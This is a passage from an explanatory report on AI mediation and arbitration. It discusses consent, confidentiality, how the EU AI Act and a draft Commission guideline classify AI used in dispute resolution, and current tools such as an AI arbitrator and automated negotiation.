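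Secrecy and accountability also conflict. To prove what the mediator told her, the tenant needs a record of the chat, but deleting that record is the safest way to protect secrets. As a compromise, each party could keep a copy of their own private session while the service deletes everything else. But then outside auditors couldn't use data from real disputes to look for bias.

### What consent should cover

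People can't give informed consent to AI mediation if they don't know the mediator is an AI. Researchers in both the jersey experiment and the pre-mediation study at first didn't tell participants they were dealing with an AI. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, now restricts this in real services. Its transparency duties, including rules on informing users, took effect on 2 August 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

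The parties should be told not only that the mediator is an AI, but also who pays for the service, whether it will suggest terms or predict a court's ruling, and who can read the private sessions. The service should explain that a proposal may reveal something about a party's limit even if the mediator never states it. Each party should be able to switch to a human mediator or leave without a penalty, since a tenant who must use the landlord's chatbot to get her deposit back has little choice about taking part.

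Both sides have to agree to the use of AI. If one party's lawyer pastes the other side's confidential offer into a chatbot, the lawyer does so without that side's consent.

### The EU's rules

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) places strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. The list also includes AI "to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", which includes arbitration and mediation. The Act's introductory text limits the rule on alternative dispute resolution to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties.

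The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) turn this into two conditions. The outcome must have legal effects for at least one party, and the AI's purpose must be to help the dispute-resolution body with the facts and the law. A voluntary agreement does not meet the first condition. Applied to some typical uses, the draft gives these results:

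| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Helping an arbitrator apply the law before a binding award | Yes |
| Predicting a court's ruling in a mediation that ends in a voluntary agreement | No |
| The same, but a court then makes the agreement enforceable | Unclear |
| Only transcribing a hearing | No |

Most AI mediation would therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even if the mediator gives legal opinions. The draft's reasoning, that mediated agreements generally lack binding legal force, is weak. In many countries a party can sue over a broken settlement as it could over any other contract. The draft also acknowledges that EU law lets parties have their agreement made enforceable, with the same effect as a judgment, and leaves legal effects to national law.

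The SCC Arbitration Institute (2026) and fifteen other institutions object to another part of the draft. In July they asked the Commission to apply the high-risk duties to AI that an arbitral tribunal uses to decide a case, but not to software that an institution uses for administration. They argue that the tribunal makes the decision and should answer for it. That division wouldn't work for a company whose AI mediator both handles administration and proposes the settlement.

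In July 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act so that the high-risk rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027. A system put on the market before that date is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a provider could launch one in November 2027 and avoid the rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

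An amended EU directive on disputes between consumers and traders will give consumers some separate protection. Dispute-resolution bodies will have to tell the parties in advance if they use automated means in decision-making, and the parties can then ask for a qualified person to review the outcome. The directive also covers bodies that only propose a solution or bring the parties together, so it applies to some mediation that the high-risk rules don't cover. But the Commission's draft excludes purely administrative or technical tasks, and it is uncertain whether a chatbot that only helps people talk would count as part of the decision-making. Member states have until 20 September 2028 to apply the new rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 amending Directive 2013/11/EU on alternative dispute resolution*.

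### What is in use

AI has advanced furthest in arbitration and in software that matches offers, neither of which is mediation. In September 2025, the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided from documents without a hearing. A human arbitrator reviews its work. This is consistent with the AI Act's introductory text, in which the European Union (2024) states that final decision-making in court "must remain a human-driven activity".

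*(A)I rest my case* (Duncan, Leroni and Mahomed, 2026) reports that eBay's online resolution center handled about 60 million disputes a year at its peak. This shows that people will use software to settle small claims, but the center long predates today's language models, and the number of cases doesn't show whether the results were fair. The paper also describes automated negotiation, in which each side enters a confidential figure and an algorithm looks for an overlap. Neither side sees the other's figure, although they may be able to calculate it from the result.

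Duncan and colleagues describe online mediation in which a human mediator runs the talks and AI does administrative work in the background. They consider translating and summarizing documents largely uncontroversial, but want much closer scrutiny of tools that predict outcomes or score people's credibility. Dyspute.ai's AI mediator proposes terms itself, but no results from its pilots are public.

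In peace mediation, AI has mostly helped human mediators listen to more people. In 2020, for example, the United Nations used a platform with AI analysis to consult hundreds of Yemenis at once about the peace process. Their answers could inform the UN envoy, who still had to mediate.
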